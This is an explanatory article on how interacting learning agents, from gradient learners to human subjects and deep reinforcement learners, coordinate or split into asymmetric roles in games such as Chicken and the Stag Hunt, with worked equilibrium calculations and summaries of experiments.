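# How interacting learning agents coordinate and settle into different roles

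## Games, equilibria and learning agents

A learning agent adjusts its behavior based on the results of its past actions. When several agents learn in the same environment, each is part of what the others are learning about, so a change in one agent's behavior alters what is best for the rest. Sometimes the agents all come to behave in the same way, and sometimes they settle into different roles, with one taking the risky course and another giving way, even though nobody designed them to differ.

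*Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) reports a small experiment in which two software agents were trained to cross each other's path on a grid without colliding. One agent learned to go straight to its target every time, while the other learned to wait or step aside. This is surprising because both agents had the same kind of learning algorithm, the same rewards and mirror-image starting positions, so it would seem more natural for each to give way a little.

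Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, provides most of the vocabulary for describing how learning agents coordinate and settle into roles. A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that the player tries to maximize on average. For a trained agent, it is the reward.

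### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road, and each can go straight or swerve. Biologists call this game Hawk-Dove, where animals either fight over a resource or back off. In the table, the row driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Go straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Going straight is the risky action because it gives the highest payoff if the other driver swerves and the lowest if the other driver also goes straight. Swerving is the cautious action because its lowest possible payoff is 0.

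The usual notion of a settled outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both drivers swerve, either could get 40 instead of 30 by going straight, so this outcome is not an equilibrium, even though it has the largest total payoff in the table. If both go straight, either could get 0 instead of −30 by swerving, so this outcome is not an equilibrium either. The two remaining cells, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, are both equilibria, because the driver who goes straight would drop from 40 to 30 by swerving, and the one who swerves would drop from 0 to −30 by going straight.

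Game theorists call these equilibria pure because neither driver chooses at random. They are also asymmetric, because the drivers act differently even though the table gives them the same options and payoffs. The driver who swerves earns nothing but cannot do better by changing only their own move.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers use a mixed strategy, meaning that each chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability *p*. Then the average payoffs are:

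- going straight: 40(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 40 − 70*p*
- swerving: 30(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 30 − 30*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 1/4. If each driver goes straight a quarter of the time, neither can gain by changing. This is the game's only symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which both drivers use the same strategy. Each driver earns 30 × 3/4 = 22.5 on average, and they crash one time in sixteen.

In this equilibrium, each driver is indifferent between its two actions. It would earn 22.5 with any mixture as long as the other driver went straight a quarter of the time, so it has no reason to keep to exactly a quarter itself. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an explanatory essay on evolutionary game theory, calls this kind of equilibrium weak. In a strict equilibrium, such as the two pure ones in Chicken, a player who deviates alone earns less.

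The same essay notes that a mixed strategy can describe either one agent that randomises or a population in which a quarter of the members always go straight and the rest always swerve. The probabilities are the same for a single meeting between strangers, but only in the population have the agents taken up different roles.

### A signal that both drivers can see

In the mixed equilibrium the drivers randomise independently, so they sometimes crash. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses a more general concept that allows the random events guiding the players to be linked. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions with the following property. If a joint action is drawn from it and each player is told only its own part, no player can expect to gain by deviating while the others follow theirs.

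A traffic light picks a combination of colours at random, and each driver sees only its own colour. Suppose first that the light always shows green to one driver and red to the other, with even odds of who gets green. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red and does best to go, and a driver who sees red knows that the other has green and does best to swerve. No one crashes, but each driver earns 40 half the time and 0 the other half. This averages 20, less than the 22.5 they would each average by mixing independently, because the light also prevents both drivers from swerving and earning 30 each.

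A better light sometimes shows red to both. Let *a* be the probability of double red and *b* the probability of each split, so that *a* + 2*b* = 1. A driver with green still knows that the other has red, and obeys. The difficulty lies with a driver who sees red, since the other may have red as well, and then going straight would bring 40. On the occasions when a driver sees red, the other swerves and goes straight in the proportion *a* to *b*. Leaving out a common factor, the payoffs are:

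- obeying: 30*a*
- going straight anyway: 40*a* − 30*b*

So drivers obey only if *a* is at most 3*b*. Each driver's average payoff is 30*a* + 40*b*, which equals 30 − 20*b*, and the best light therefore makes *b* as small as obedience allows. That gives *b* = 1/5 and *a* = 3/5: both swerve 60% of the time, and each of the two splits comes up 20% of the time. The payoff is 26 each. (Letting the light send both drivers straight now and then would only lower it.)

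At this point a driver who sees red knows there is a 3/4 probability that the other driver also has red, and is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. If double reds were any more likely, drivers would start to run them. For the same reason, a light cannot keep the drivers at 30 each by always signalling both to swerve, because they would disobey it.

If the drivers tossed a coin to choose among the three Nash equilibria, they could average at most 22.5 each. The signal adds another 3.5 each by leaving each driver partly unsure what the other will do. Aumann made the same point with a version of Chicken in which independent mixing gives each player 4⅔ and a correlated equilibrium gives each player 5.

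The signal can be anything both drivers observe, as long as each expects the other to act on it. For example, they can go by which of them is approaching from the right, without any installed device.

### The Stag Hunt

The other game that matters here comes from a passage in Rousseau in which one of a group of deer hunters leaves his post to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats it as a model of the social contract. A hunter can catch a hare alone but needs help to catch a stag, which is worth more. In the basic version, hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag yields 4 with a partner and 0 without one. Skyrms also allows for a variant in which a hare is worth more when the other hunter is after the stag, because nobody competes for it. The payoffs below have that feature.

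| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting stag is the risky action and hunting hare is the cautious one. It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, since a hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since a hunter who switched to stag would get nothing. Both pure equilibria are symmetric because the two hunters choose the same action in each.

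Which action is better depends on what the other hunter is likely to do. If the other hunts stag with probability *q*, then hunting stag earns 4*q* on average and hunting hare earns 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. Stag is therefore better only when *q* is above 2/3. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which both hunt stag with probability 2/3, and it pays each hunter about 2.67 on average.

Hunting stag is worth trying only when a hunter is fairly confident that its partner will do the same. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. But against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5, which makes hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, as *Playing it Safe* (2023) defines the term. Skyrms describes the hunters as pulled between mutual benefit and personal risk, and says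 that they need some trust to reach the stag equilibrium.

A signal such as a traffic light would help the hunters less than the drivers. It can't give the hunters more than 4 each, because 4 is the highest payoff in the table and they can already get it in an ordinary equilibrium. It could help only by making each hunter more confident that the other will hunt the stag.

### Shared conventions and divided roles

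Both games have several equilibria, and a pair of agents has to end up in one of them. But the two games leave different things open.

The Stag Hunt is a coordination game, in which agents do best by matching each other's choices. A pair that settles will share one convention, which may be either the risky one (hunting stag) or the cautious one (hunting hare). Both hunters prefer the stag convention, and both are equally worse off if they settle on hare.

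Chicken is an anti-coordination game, in which the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other agent does. In either pure equilibrium, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The two equilibria differ in who does which, and the drivers' interests conflict over this because one role is worth 40 and the other 0. O'Connor (2025), in *Evolving a Gendered Division of Labor*, a lecture on how social learning can produce such divisions, gives the example of the tango, in which one partner must lead and the other follow. She prefers the name "complementary coordination games" because the players are still coordinating, and two dancers who both lead fail at this in much the same way as two hunters who go after different animals.

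A third game is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the boxing match and the other the ballet. In Aumann's version, meeting at a given event pays 2 to the one who prefers it and 1 to the other, and failing to meet pays both of them 0. The two pure equilibria are both going to the boxing match and both going to the ballet. The players want to match, as in the Stag Hunt, but each prefers a different equilibrium, as in Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium, they choose independently, and each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet only four times in nine and earn an average of 2/3 each. If they instead let a coin toss that both can see decide where they go, they earn an average of 1.5 each, and neither has any reason to ignore the result.

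Whether the couple need to match or divide roles depends partly on how their actions are described. If the actions are called "boxing" and "ballet", the players need to do the same thing, but if they are called "insist on my favourite" and "give in", one player needs to insist while the other gives in, as in Chicken. The second description is more useful for studying roles because it gives both players identical options and payoffs, so any lasting difference between them must come from something else. No such redescription turns the Stag Hunt into a game of divided roles. Its two hunters already have identical options and payoffs under the plain labels, and they need to match.

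A role is a lasting difference in behaviour between agents in the same interaction. One driver going first at a single crossing does not establish a role, and neither does taking turns over many crossings. Drivers who alternated perfectly would never crash and would average 20 each, but neither would have a lasting tendency to go first. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which studies agents playing plain Chicken, requires a lasting difference in its definition of dominance. Two agents are in a dominance relationship if they tend to play one of the two asymmetric equilibria but not both. The paper compares how aggressively each agent has played against the other over a period, and counts the pair only if the gap passes a threshold.

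### Caution without risk aversion

An agent can always give way without being averse to risk. Risk aversion is a preference for a sure payoff over a gamble with the same average payoff, or even a somewhat higher one. A driver whose opponent always goes straight gets a certain 0 by swerving and a certain −30 by going straight, so any agent that prefers more to less will swerve. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its average payoff will hunt hare whenever it puts the chance that its partner hunts stag below 2/3.

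In Reddi and Vinnicombe's experiment, both agents aimed to maximise their expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. They had the same attitude to risk, so risk attitude could not explain which agent waited.

Risk aversion can still make an agent more cautious. If a hunter valued each payoff at its square root, so that additional gains counted for less and less, the confidence it needed before hunting stag would rise from 67% to about 84%. But its choice alone would not show whether it was risk-averse or doubted its partner. The laboratory experiment in *Do Players' Beliefs or Risk Attitudes Determine The Equilibrium Selections* tested the two explanations in people. It used choices between lotteries to measure each subject's attitude to risk, and separately used a scoring rule to elicit what the subject expected the opponent to do. In coordination games with two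 players and two actions, the subjects' choices were best replies to their stated beliefs, and their risk attitudes did not explain the choices. This evidence covers only people in one family of games, but it suggests examining what an agent expects of the others before its attitude to risk.

### What counts as a learning agent

In an equilibrium, no player has reason to change strategy alone, but the definition leaves out how players get there. Aumann pointed out that the justification for playing an equilibrium is circular, because each player has reason to play its part only if it expects the other to do the same. The problem is worse when there are several equilibria, since it is then unclear even which part each player should play.

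*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* distinguishes two ways in which theorists have tried to explain how players reach an equilibrium. In one approach, they assume highly rational players who have a great deal of knowledge in common and reason about the game and each other's beliefs. According to the essay, even these assumptions may not determine which of several equilibria the players will choose. In the other approach, theorists assume players of modest ability who adapt by trial and error, imitation or reinforcement, and work out where that process leads. They can then study how the equilibrium reached depends on the learning rule and the starting point.

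A learning agent in this sense is a rule that changes a strategy in response to payoffs or observed play. It need not know the payoff table or represent the other agent as an agent. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulated one-off Chicken and found that agents with a brute-force strategy had a significant advantage over learners that adjusted to them. When two brute-force agents met, they converged on the outcome that was catastrophic for both and stayed there, taking a loss every round.

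Three kinds of learning rule come up repeatedly in research on these games.

**Gradient learning.** The agent adjusts a number, such as its probability of going straight, by a small step in whichever direction would raise its expected payoff against the other agent's current strategy. In the Chicken table above, raising that probability changes the expected payoff at the rate 10 − 40*p*, where *p* is the other driver's probability of going straight. The learner therefore becomes more likely to go straight when *p* is below 1/4 and less likely when it is above. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, calls this the "naive" gradient because the calculation treats the other agent as fixed when it is also learning.

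In **reinforcement learning**, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that have brought more reward. It doesn't need a formula for the payoffs. Reddi and Vinnicombe used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates how much long-run reward each action will bring in each situation.

In **best reply to a forecast**, an agent predicts what the other agent will do and takes the action with the highest expected payoff against that prediction. The simplest forecast is that the other agent will repeat its last action. Skyrms uses this rule for some of his hunters.

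The same forecast can lead an agent to take the risky action in one game and avoid it in the other. Suppose an agent expects the other to take the risky action, going straight in Chicken or hunting stag in the Stag Hunt, with probability 90%. In Chicken, going straight would earn it −23 on average and swerving 3, so it swerves. In the Stag Hunt, stag would earn 3.6 on average and hare 2.9, so it hunts stag. If the forecast drops to 10%, both choices flip. The agent goes straight in Chicken, which earns 33 on average compared with 27 for swerving, and hunts hare in the Stag Hunt, which earns 2.1 compared with 0.4 for stag.

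## When learning splits agents into roles and when it aligns them

Chicken and the Stag Hunt both create a feedback loop between learning agents, but it pushes them toward opposite actions in Chicken and toward the same action in the Stag Hunt. If one driver in Chicken becomes a little more likely to go straight, going straight becomes less attractive to the other driver. As the other driver swerves more often, going straight becomes more attractive to the first. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who goes after stag more often makes stag more attractive to its partner, and as the partner hunts stag more often, stag becomes more attractive to the first hunter.

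### A small gap in Chicken

Let *x* be the probability that driver A goes straight and *y* the probability that driver B does. Both use gradient learning. A's expected payoff rises with *x* at the rate 10 − 40*y*, and B's rises with *y* at the rate 10 − 40*x*. With a step size *η*, one round of learning therefore gives:

- new *x* = *x* + *η*(10 − 40*y*)
- new *y* = *y* + *η*(10 − 40*x*)

Both rates are zero when *x* = *y* = 1/4, so two agents that started exactly at the mixed equilibrium would stay there. To find out what happens to agents that start near it, subtract one line from the other, and then add them:

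- new (*x* − *y*) = (1 + 40*η*)(*x* − *y*)
- new (*x* + *y* − 1/2) = (1 − 40*η*)(*x* + *y* − 1/2)

The gap between the agents grows at every step, while their total returns to 1/2. This calculation is exact until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, because the rates are linear. In most games, a calculation like this is only an approximation near the equilibrium.

Suppose A starts at 0.26, B starts at 0.24, and the step size is 0.001. A's rate is 10 − 9.6 = 0.4, so A moves up to 0.2604. B's rate is 10 − 10.4 = −0.4, so B moves down to 0.2396. The gap between them grows by 4% with each step.

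| Step | A goes straight | B goes straight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.272 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 40 | 0.298 | 0.202 | 0.096 |
| 60 | 0.355 | 0.145 | 0.210 |
| 80 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.461 |
| 100 | 0.679 | 0 | 0.679 |
| 133 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B's probability of going straight reaches 0 at step 83 and stays there. From then on, A's probability of going straight rises by 0.01 a step until it always goes straight. B's average payoff falls from about 22 at the start to 0 at the end, even though each change B made was an improvement given what A was doing at the time.

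The agents can separate even if they don't start near the equilibrium. If A starts at 0.60 and B at 0.58, a crash is likely, so both back off. After 45 steps, B falls below 1/4 while A is still at about 0.36. A then has reason to go back up, and the two separate as before.

The point (1/4, 1/4) is a saddle, meaning that the learning process approaches it from some directions and moves away from it in others. The line *x* = *y* separates two basins of attraction, which are the sets of starting points from which learning ends at a given equilibrium. Whichever agent starts higher ends up going straight, and the agents reach the mixture only if they start exactly equal and stay equal. Unequal learning speeds tilt the dividing line, but there are still two basins.

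### The same calculation for the Stag Hunt

Now let *x* and *y* be the probabilities of hunting stag. A's payoff rises with *x* at the rate 3*y* − 2, and B's rises with *y* at the rate 3*x* − 2. Both rates are zero at 2/3. The other agent's probability now enters with a plus sign, which reverses the result:

- new (*x* − *y*) = (1 − 3*η*)(*x* − *y*)
- new (*x* + *y* − 4/3) = (1 + 3*η*)(*x* + *y* − 4/3)

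The gap between the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag closes, and their sum moves away from 4/3. Suppose A starts with a probability of 0.70 and B with 0.60, and the step size is 0.01 to make up for the smaller payoffs. At first A hunts stag less often, because B's probability is below 2/3, and B hunts it more often, because A's is above 2/3. But their average is 0.65, which is below 2/3, so B's rise doesn't last. After 50 steps they are at 0.605 and 0.583, and after 125 steps both always hunt hare. If A had started at 0.75, the average would have been above 2/3 and both would have ended up always hunting stag.

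In Chicken, the difference between the agents determines who takes which role, while in the Stag Hunt, their average determines which convention they share.

### The general rule and its limits

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out what gradient learners do in every game with two players and two actions. The result depends on each player's cross-effect, which is the change in that player's rate as the other's probability goes from 0 to 1. It is −40 for both drivers and +3 for both hunters. If the mixed equilibrium lies strictly between 0 and 1 for both players, there are three cases:

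- If both cross-effects are negative, the players end up taking opposite actions.
- If both are positive, they end up taking the same action.
- If one is positive and the other negative, they chase each other in circles around the mixed equilibrium.

The circling case includes matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Singh and colleagues proved that even there the players' average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, although their strategies never settle.

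The condition about the mixed equilibrium matters. Suppose a crash in Chicken gave each driver a payoff of 5 instead of −30. A's rate would become 10 − 5*y*. The cross-effect is still negative, but the rate is positive whatever B does, so both drivers learn to go straight. The game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which going straight is always better for each driver, but both do worse than if they had both swerved.

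The rule also assumes that an agent's own probability has no effect on its rate. This is true when the agent mixes two actions. It often fails when the action is a quantity, such as a speed, because the benefit of going faster may shrink as the speed rises. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions for stability that include this effect. In a symmetric game, these conditions imply that a negative cross-effect splits the agents only if it is larger in size than the agent's effect on its own rate. For example, suppose each driver's payoff were also reduced by 30(*x* − 1/4)² for straying from a quarter. Its own choice would then reduce its rate by 60 per unit, while the other driver's choice would reduce it by 40. In the run above, the gap would shrink by 2% a step instead of growing by 4%.

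Exploration is another limit. Reinforcement learners usually take some actions at random to learn what rewards they bring. In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) studied agents that choose actions with higher rewards more often, with a "temperature" that sets how much randomness remains. Above a critical temperature, both coordination and anti-coordination games have only one resting point, which the agents reach from any starting strategies.

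Putting the Chicken payoffs into the equations gives a critical temperature of about 9.3. At that temperature, a driver that estimates one action to be worth 10 more than the other still chooses the worse one about a quarter of the time. At higher temperatures, the drivers choose more randomly and never settle into different roles, and each goes straight between 37% and 50% of the time.

Learning rules that keep an internal state as well as a current strategy can hold agents at a mixture that plain gradient learning would leave. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) does this for a simple coordination game, but only by giving at least one player a rule that is unstable by itself, meaning its internal state would grow without bound against an opponent that never changed. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) finds that no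 such unstable rule is needed in a class of competitive games that includes two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In games like the Stag Hunt, a rule that becomes unstable against a steady partner would be an odd choice for an agent.

### One population or two

Evolutionary game theorists often study large populations instead of pairs. Suppose that drivers from a single population meet at random, and that each always goes straight or always swerves. What changes over time is *s*, the share that goes straight. A standard model of imitation and natural selection, the replicator dynamics, makes an action's share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. For the Chicken table this gives

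d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(10 − 40*s*).

The share of drivers who go straight rises when it is below 1/4 and falls when it is above. It settles at 1/4 from any starting point except 0 and 1. Every driver faces the same mix of opponents, so when too many go straight, going straight becomes worse for everybody, and some of the drivers doing it switch.

The mixed equilibrium is only a weak equilibrium, but *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* explains why it is stable here, using the evolutionarily stable strategy. If a newcomer does as well against the established strategy as that strategy does against itself, the established strategy must do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. In Chicken, if the newcomers go straight with probability *m*, the advantage of the established mixture is 40(1/4 − *m*)², which is positive for every *m* other than 1/4.

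Now suppose there are two populations, and drivers from the north meet only drivers from the east. Each population has its own share of straight-goers, *x* and *y*:

- d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(10 − 40*y*)
- d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(10 − 40*x*)

These have the same cross-effects as the two individual learners, and the extra factors change only the speed. The mixture is again a saddle. Eventually all the drivers in one population go straight and all those in the other swerve.

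Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, showed that this result holds for any process in which the action with the higher payoff becomes more common, not just the replicator equation. They also point out that a single population is equivalent to two populations confined to the line *x* = *y*, where the difference between *x* and *y* is always zero and their total is stable.

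Whether learning splits agents into roles or aligns them depends on whether they can act differently according to which side they are on. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, give the examples of buyers who meet sellers and of animals that can see which of them reached a resource first. A single population whose members observe such a cue behaves like two populations, because each member can choose a different action in each position. Two separate learners that always face each other also fit the two-population case, because each adjusts its own probability of choosing an action in response to the other's.

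### The laboratory test

Oprea and colleagues tested these predictions on undergraduates. In their version of Hawk-Dove, two hawks got 0 each and two doves got 9 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 15 and the dove 3. In the mixed equilibrium, two-thirds of the players choose hawk.

The experiment had eight sessions, seven with 12 people and one with 10. Each session had 20 two-minute periods. Subjects could switch actions at any time and earned money continuously, at a rate that depended on what their opponents were doing at that moment. In ten of the periods, each subject played against everyone else in the room as a single population. In the other ten, the subjects were split into two fixed groups, and each played only against members of the other group. Half the sessions started with the single population and half with the two groups.

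The experimenters never told the subjects which arrangement was in force, and the screen gave no obvious clue. The payoff table stayed the same throughout. Any change in behaviour was therefore very unlikely to come from people agreeing on a plan.

The estimates below are for the end of a period. Efficiency is total earnings as a share of the maximum, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1.

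| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between groups, in percentage points | 21 | 23 | 100 | 60 |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

(The 21-point gap predicted for one population comes from chance, since two random sets of six people rarely contain equal numbers of hawks.)

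The single population reached the mixture within seconds. The two groups separated steadily, but the separation was still incomplete when the two minutes ended. On average, about one person in the hawkish group and between one and two in the dovish group were still choosing the other action. Still, the same people behaved alike in the single population and took different roles in the two groups, whichever arrangement came first. The doves ended up near the bottom of a very unequal division, although they could have resisted it.

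A computer randomly assigned everyone's starting action in each period, which made it possible to test whether starting points decide who gets which role. In 20 periods, the random start favoured a reversal of the previous period's roles, with more than two-thirds of the formerly dovish group starting as hawks and less than two-thirds of the other group doing so. The old roles returned in 9 of these periods, compared with 17 of the 19 periods in which the start favoured them. The start therefore had a large effect, but the theory predicts that the old roles would never return when the start favoured a reversal. Some memory of earlier play, or some lasting difference between the groups, must also have mattered.

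Hawk play jumped above the theory's prediction at the start of the two-group periods, then declined. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the groups were carrying on a vendetta that faded as it became expensive. They found no excess dove play, and so no sign of risk aversion.

In the single population, many individuals also seem to have specialised, with roughly two steady hawks for every steady dove.

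An earlier experiment by Friedman produced much less separation. According to Oprea and colleagues, its two-population groups stayed near the mixture in 81% of cases and came close to the predicted split in only 14%. Its subjects played 10 to 16 rounds of each game, which gave them far fewer chances to adjust than two minutes of continuous play. Groups may need more time to separate, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

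### Two trained agents on a grid

Reddi and Vinnicombe trained their two neural-network agents on a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and received a reward for reaching the opposite edge, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every time step. Its input was a set of images showing its own position, the other agent's position and the target edge. These included recent frames so that the agent could detect movement.

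In both layouts, one agent learned to go straight. The other stepped out of its way when they faced each other from opposite sides, and waited for it to pass when their paths crossed at right angles.

Reddi and Vinnicombe write the payoffs as a two-by-two game. An agent gets the most by going straight while the other avoids it, less by avoiding, and least by colliding. The cross-effect is the collision payoff minus the payoff for going straight unobstructed. It is negative, so the rule for gradient learners predicts that the agents will split into different roles. However, the agents were deep Q-learners, so the rule is at best a guide to their behavior.

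Their own explanation is timing. Both agents begin by finding a rough route. Whichever reaches its target first starts to shorten its route to avoid the time penalty. The other then has to learn while the first is already moving in a straight line, so its best course is to keep clear.

This fits the mechanism in the Chicken calculation, in which a small early lead grows into a role. But the paper is short and doesn't report the number of training runs or how often the split appeared. It also doesn't test whether an agent given a head start takes the straight path. It is best read as an example of the effect rather than evidence of how common it is.

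### When agents learn from small samples

All the results so far that predict a split assume that agents move towards whichever action currently pays better. An agent that has seen only a few interactions can easily misjudge which action that is. Arigapudi and colleagues show that such mistakes can lead two populations to settle at an inefficient mixture instead of splitting into roles.

In the main model, new agents occasionally replace members of two large populations. Each newcomer observes *k* randomly chosen members of the other population and plays the best reply to that sample from then on. The sample size *k* may differ between newcomers.

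Suppose that, with the payoffs in the Chicken table, the populations are close to a complete split. Nearly everyone in population A goes straight and nearly everyone in population B swerves, but a small fraction *ε* in each does the opposite. A newcomer to A sees one of B's rare straight-goers in its sample of *k* drivers with probability about *kε*. It should swerve if at least a quarter of its sample goes straight (the model has it swerve in a tie), so one straight-goer is enough to make it swerve if *k* is at most 4. A newcomer to B sees mostly straight-goers, and a single swerver makes it go straight only if *k* = 1, because the swerver is then its whole sample.

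Suppose 75% of newcomers see one opponent and 25% see three. The fraction of newcomers who deviate is then (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3)*ε* = 1.5*ε* in A and 0.75*ε* in B. The product of the two multipliers is 1.125, which is above 1, so deviations in each population amplify those in the other and the split breaks down. If the better-informed 25% see only two opponents, the product is 0.94 and the split is stable. Seeing a third opponent destabilises the roles because it makes newcomers to A more likely to notice a rare straight-goer, and they still overreact to it.

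In the version with samples of one and three, both populations end with about 45% of drivers going straight. Drivers crash in a fifth of their meetings and earn about 12.8 on average, compared with 22.5 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 20 under a complete split.

This mixture is stable for a reason similar to the one in the earlier calculation. If the share of straight-goers in one population rises by one percentage point, the share of newcomers to the other population who choose to go straight falls by slightly less than one point, so a gap between the populations shrinks. The gap would grow if that share fell by more than one point.

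When newcomers sample actions, the populations reach the mixture only under fairly narrow conditions. If everyone has the same sample size, and it is at least two, the populations split from almost any starting point. Reaching the mixture requires a combination of small and larger samples, and payoffs that clearly favour one of the two actions. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of newcomers see two opponents, 70% see fifty, and the payoffs strongly favour hawks. A small change in the other population doesn't alter the choice that all the newcomers with large samples make, so only the remaining 30% respond. About 88% of starting points lead to the mixture.

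The mixture is stable under broader conditions when newcomers don't know the payoff table and instead compare the payoffs from *k* trials of each action. If the hawk's gain and the dove's loss are both large, it is stable for any common sample size below 20. When newcomers sampled actions, the populations settled at the symmetric mixture in about 10% of the combinations of payoffs and sample sizes that Arigapudi and colleagues computed, and split completely in about 90%. When newcomers sampled payoffs, the figures were about 40% and 50%. These percentages depend on the combinations chosen, so they are weak evidence of how often either outcome would occur in practice.

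The laboratory results do not contradict this model. Subjects in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues could see their opponents' average choices and their own payoff at every moment, which made the better action easy to find. Arigapudi and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with each subject seeing only the opponent they have just met, and predict that for suitable payoffs the populations would then stay mixed.

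Errors can also prevent agents from agreeing in coordination games like the Stag Hunt. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) finds that this failure can last with only moderate noise if some agents are much noisier than others, but requires implausibly high noise if all are equally noisy.

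## How identical agents end up in different roles

The payoffs in the Chicken table are the same for both drivers, so something else must determine which one ends up going straight. It may be a small difference in where the drivers start or how fast they learn, a label that both can see, a random draw, or their memory of earlier play.

*On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) defines precisely what it can mean for two agents to be identical. Two agents are of the same type if swapping them, and relabelling states, actions and observations to match, swaps the payoffs correspondingly under every possible policy. The two drivers are of the same type by this definition. Agents of the same type can still behave differently, because the definition concerns the environment they face, not the policies they follow.

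### Starting points and learning speeds

When both drivers learn at the same speed, the one who starts out more likely to go straight ends up in that role, even if the difference is tiny. Near the mixed equilibrium, with the step size of 0.001 used earlier, a difference of one in a million between their probabilities of going straight grows to one half in about 335 steps. Separate learners that try actions at random see different results, so their probabilities rarely stay even that close.

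Now let A learn at rate *a* and B at rate *b*:

- new *x* = *x* + *a*(10 − 40*y*)
- new *y* = *y* + *b*(10 − 40*x*)

The plain gap *x* − *y* no longer decides the outcome, but a weighted gap does. Let *D* = √*b*(*x* − 1/4) − √*a*(*y* − 1/4). Substituting the two lines above gives

new *D* = (1 + 40√(*ab*))*D*.

*D* therefore keeps its sign and grows. If it starts positive, A ends up going straight, and if it starts negative, B does. The line that separates the two outcomes is *D* = 0, or

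*y* − 1/4 = √(*b*/*a*) × (*x* − 1/4).

This line still passes through the mixed equilibrium, but its slope is now √(*b*/*a*) instead of 1. If both drivers start at the same probability *p*, then *D* = (√*a* − √*b*)(1/4 − *p*). If A learns faster, *D* is positive when *p* is below 1/4 and negative when it is above. So the faster learner takes the risky role if both start below 1/4, and gives way if both start above it.

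Suppose A's learning rate is 0.004 and B's is 0.001. If both start with a 0.20 probability of going straight, going straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving, so both probabilities rise. A's passes 1/4 at step 7, when B's is only 0.208. From then on, B does better by swerving more often, which gives A more reason to go straight. If both start at 0.60, a crash is likely, so both begin to swerve more often. A's probability of going straight drops below 1/4 at step 7, when B's is still 0.546. B then has reason to go straight more often again, while A continues to shift towards swerving.

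If the drivers start at different points, speed affects the odds of each role but doesn't decide them. When A is four times as fast, A ends up going straight from three quarters of the starting points where both are below 1/4, and from one quarter of those where both are above. The second region is nine times as large. Over all starting points, the faster driver gets the risky role 37.5% of the time and the slower one 62.5%. However large the difference in speed, the faster driver's share cannot fall below 25%, because speed makes no difference when one driver starts above 1/4 and the other below it.

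The same calculation works for any symmetric game of this kind. If *m* is the probability of the risky action in the mixed equilibrium, the faster learner gets the risky role from a fraction

1/2 + (*m* − 1/2)(1 − √(*b*/*a*))

of starting points. Being slow is an advantage on average when *m* is below one half, and a disadvantage when it is above.

Learning speed affects which outcome the agents reach, but both outcomes remain stable. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) reports a similar result for two learners who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, where one can come to exploit the other. Making one player learn up to thirty times as fast as the other did not change the set of stable points.

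### The Red King effect

The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that fast-evolving species have an advantage over slower ones, for instance because they can escape their parasites. But in *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) modeled two species that benefit each other and found that the slower-evolving one was likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits.

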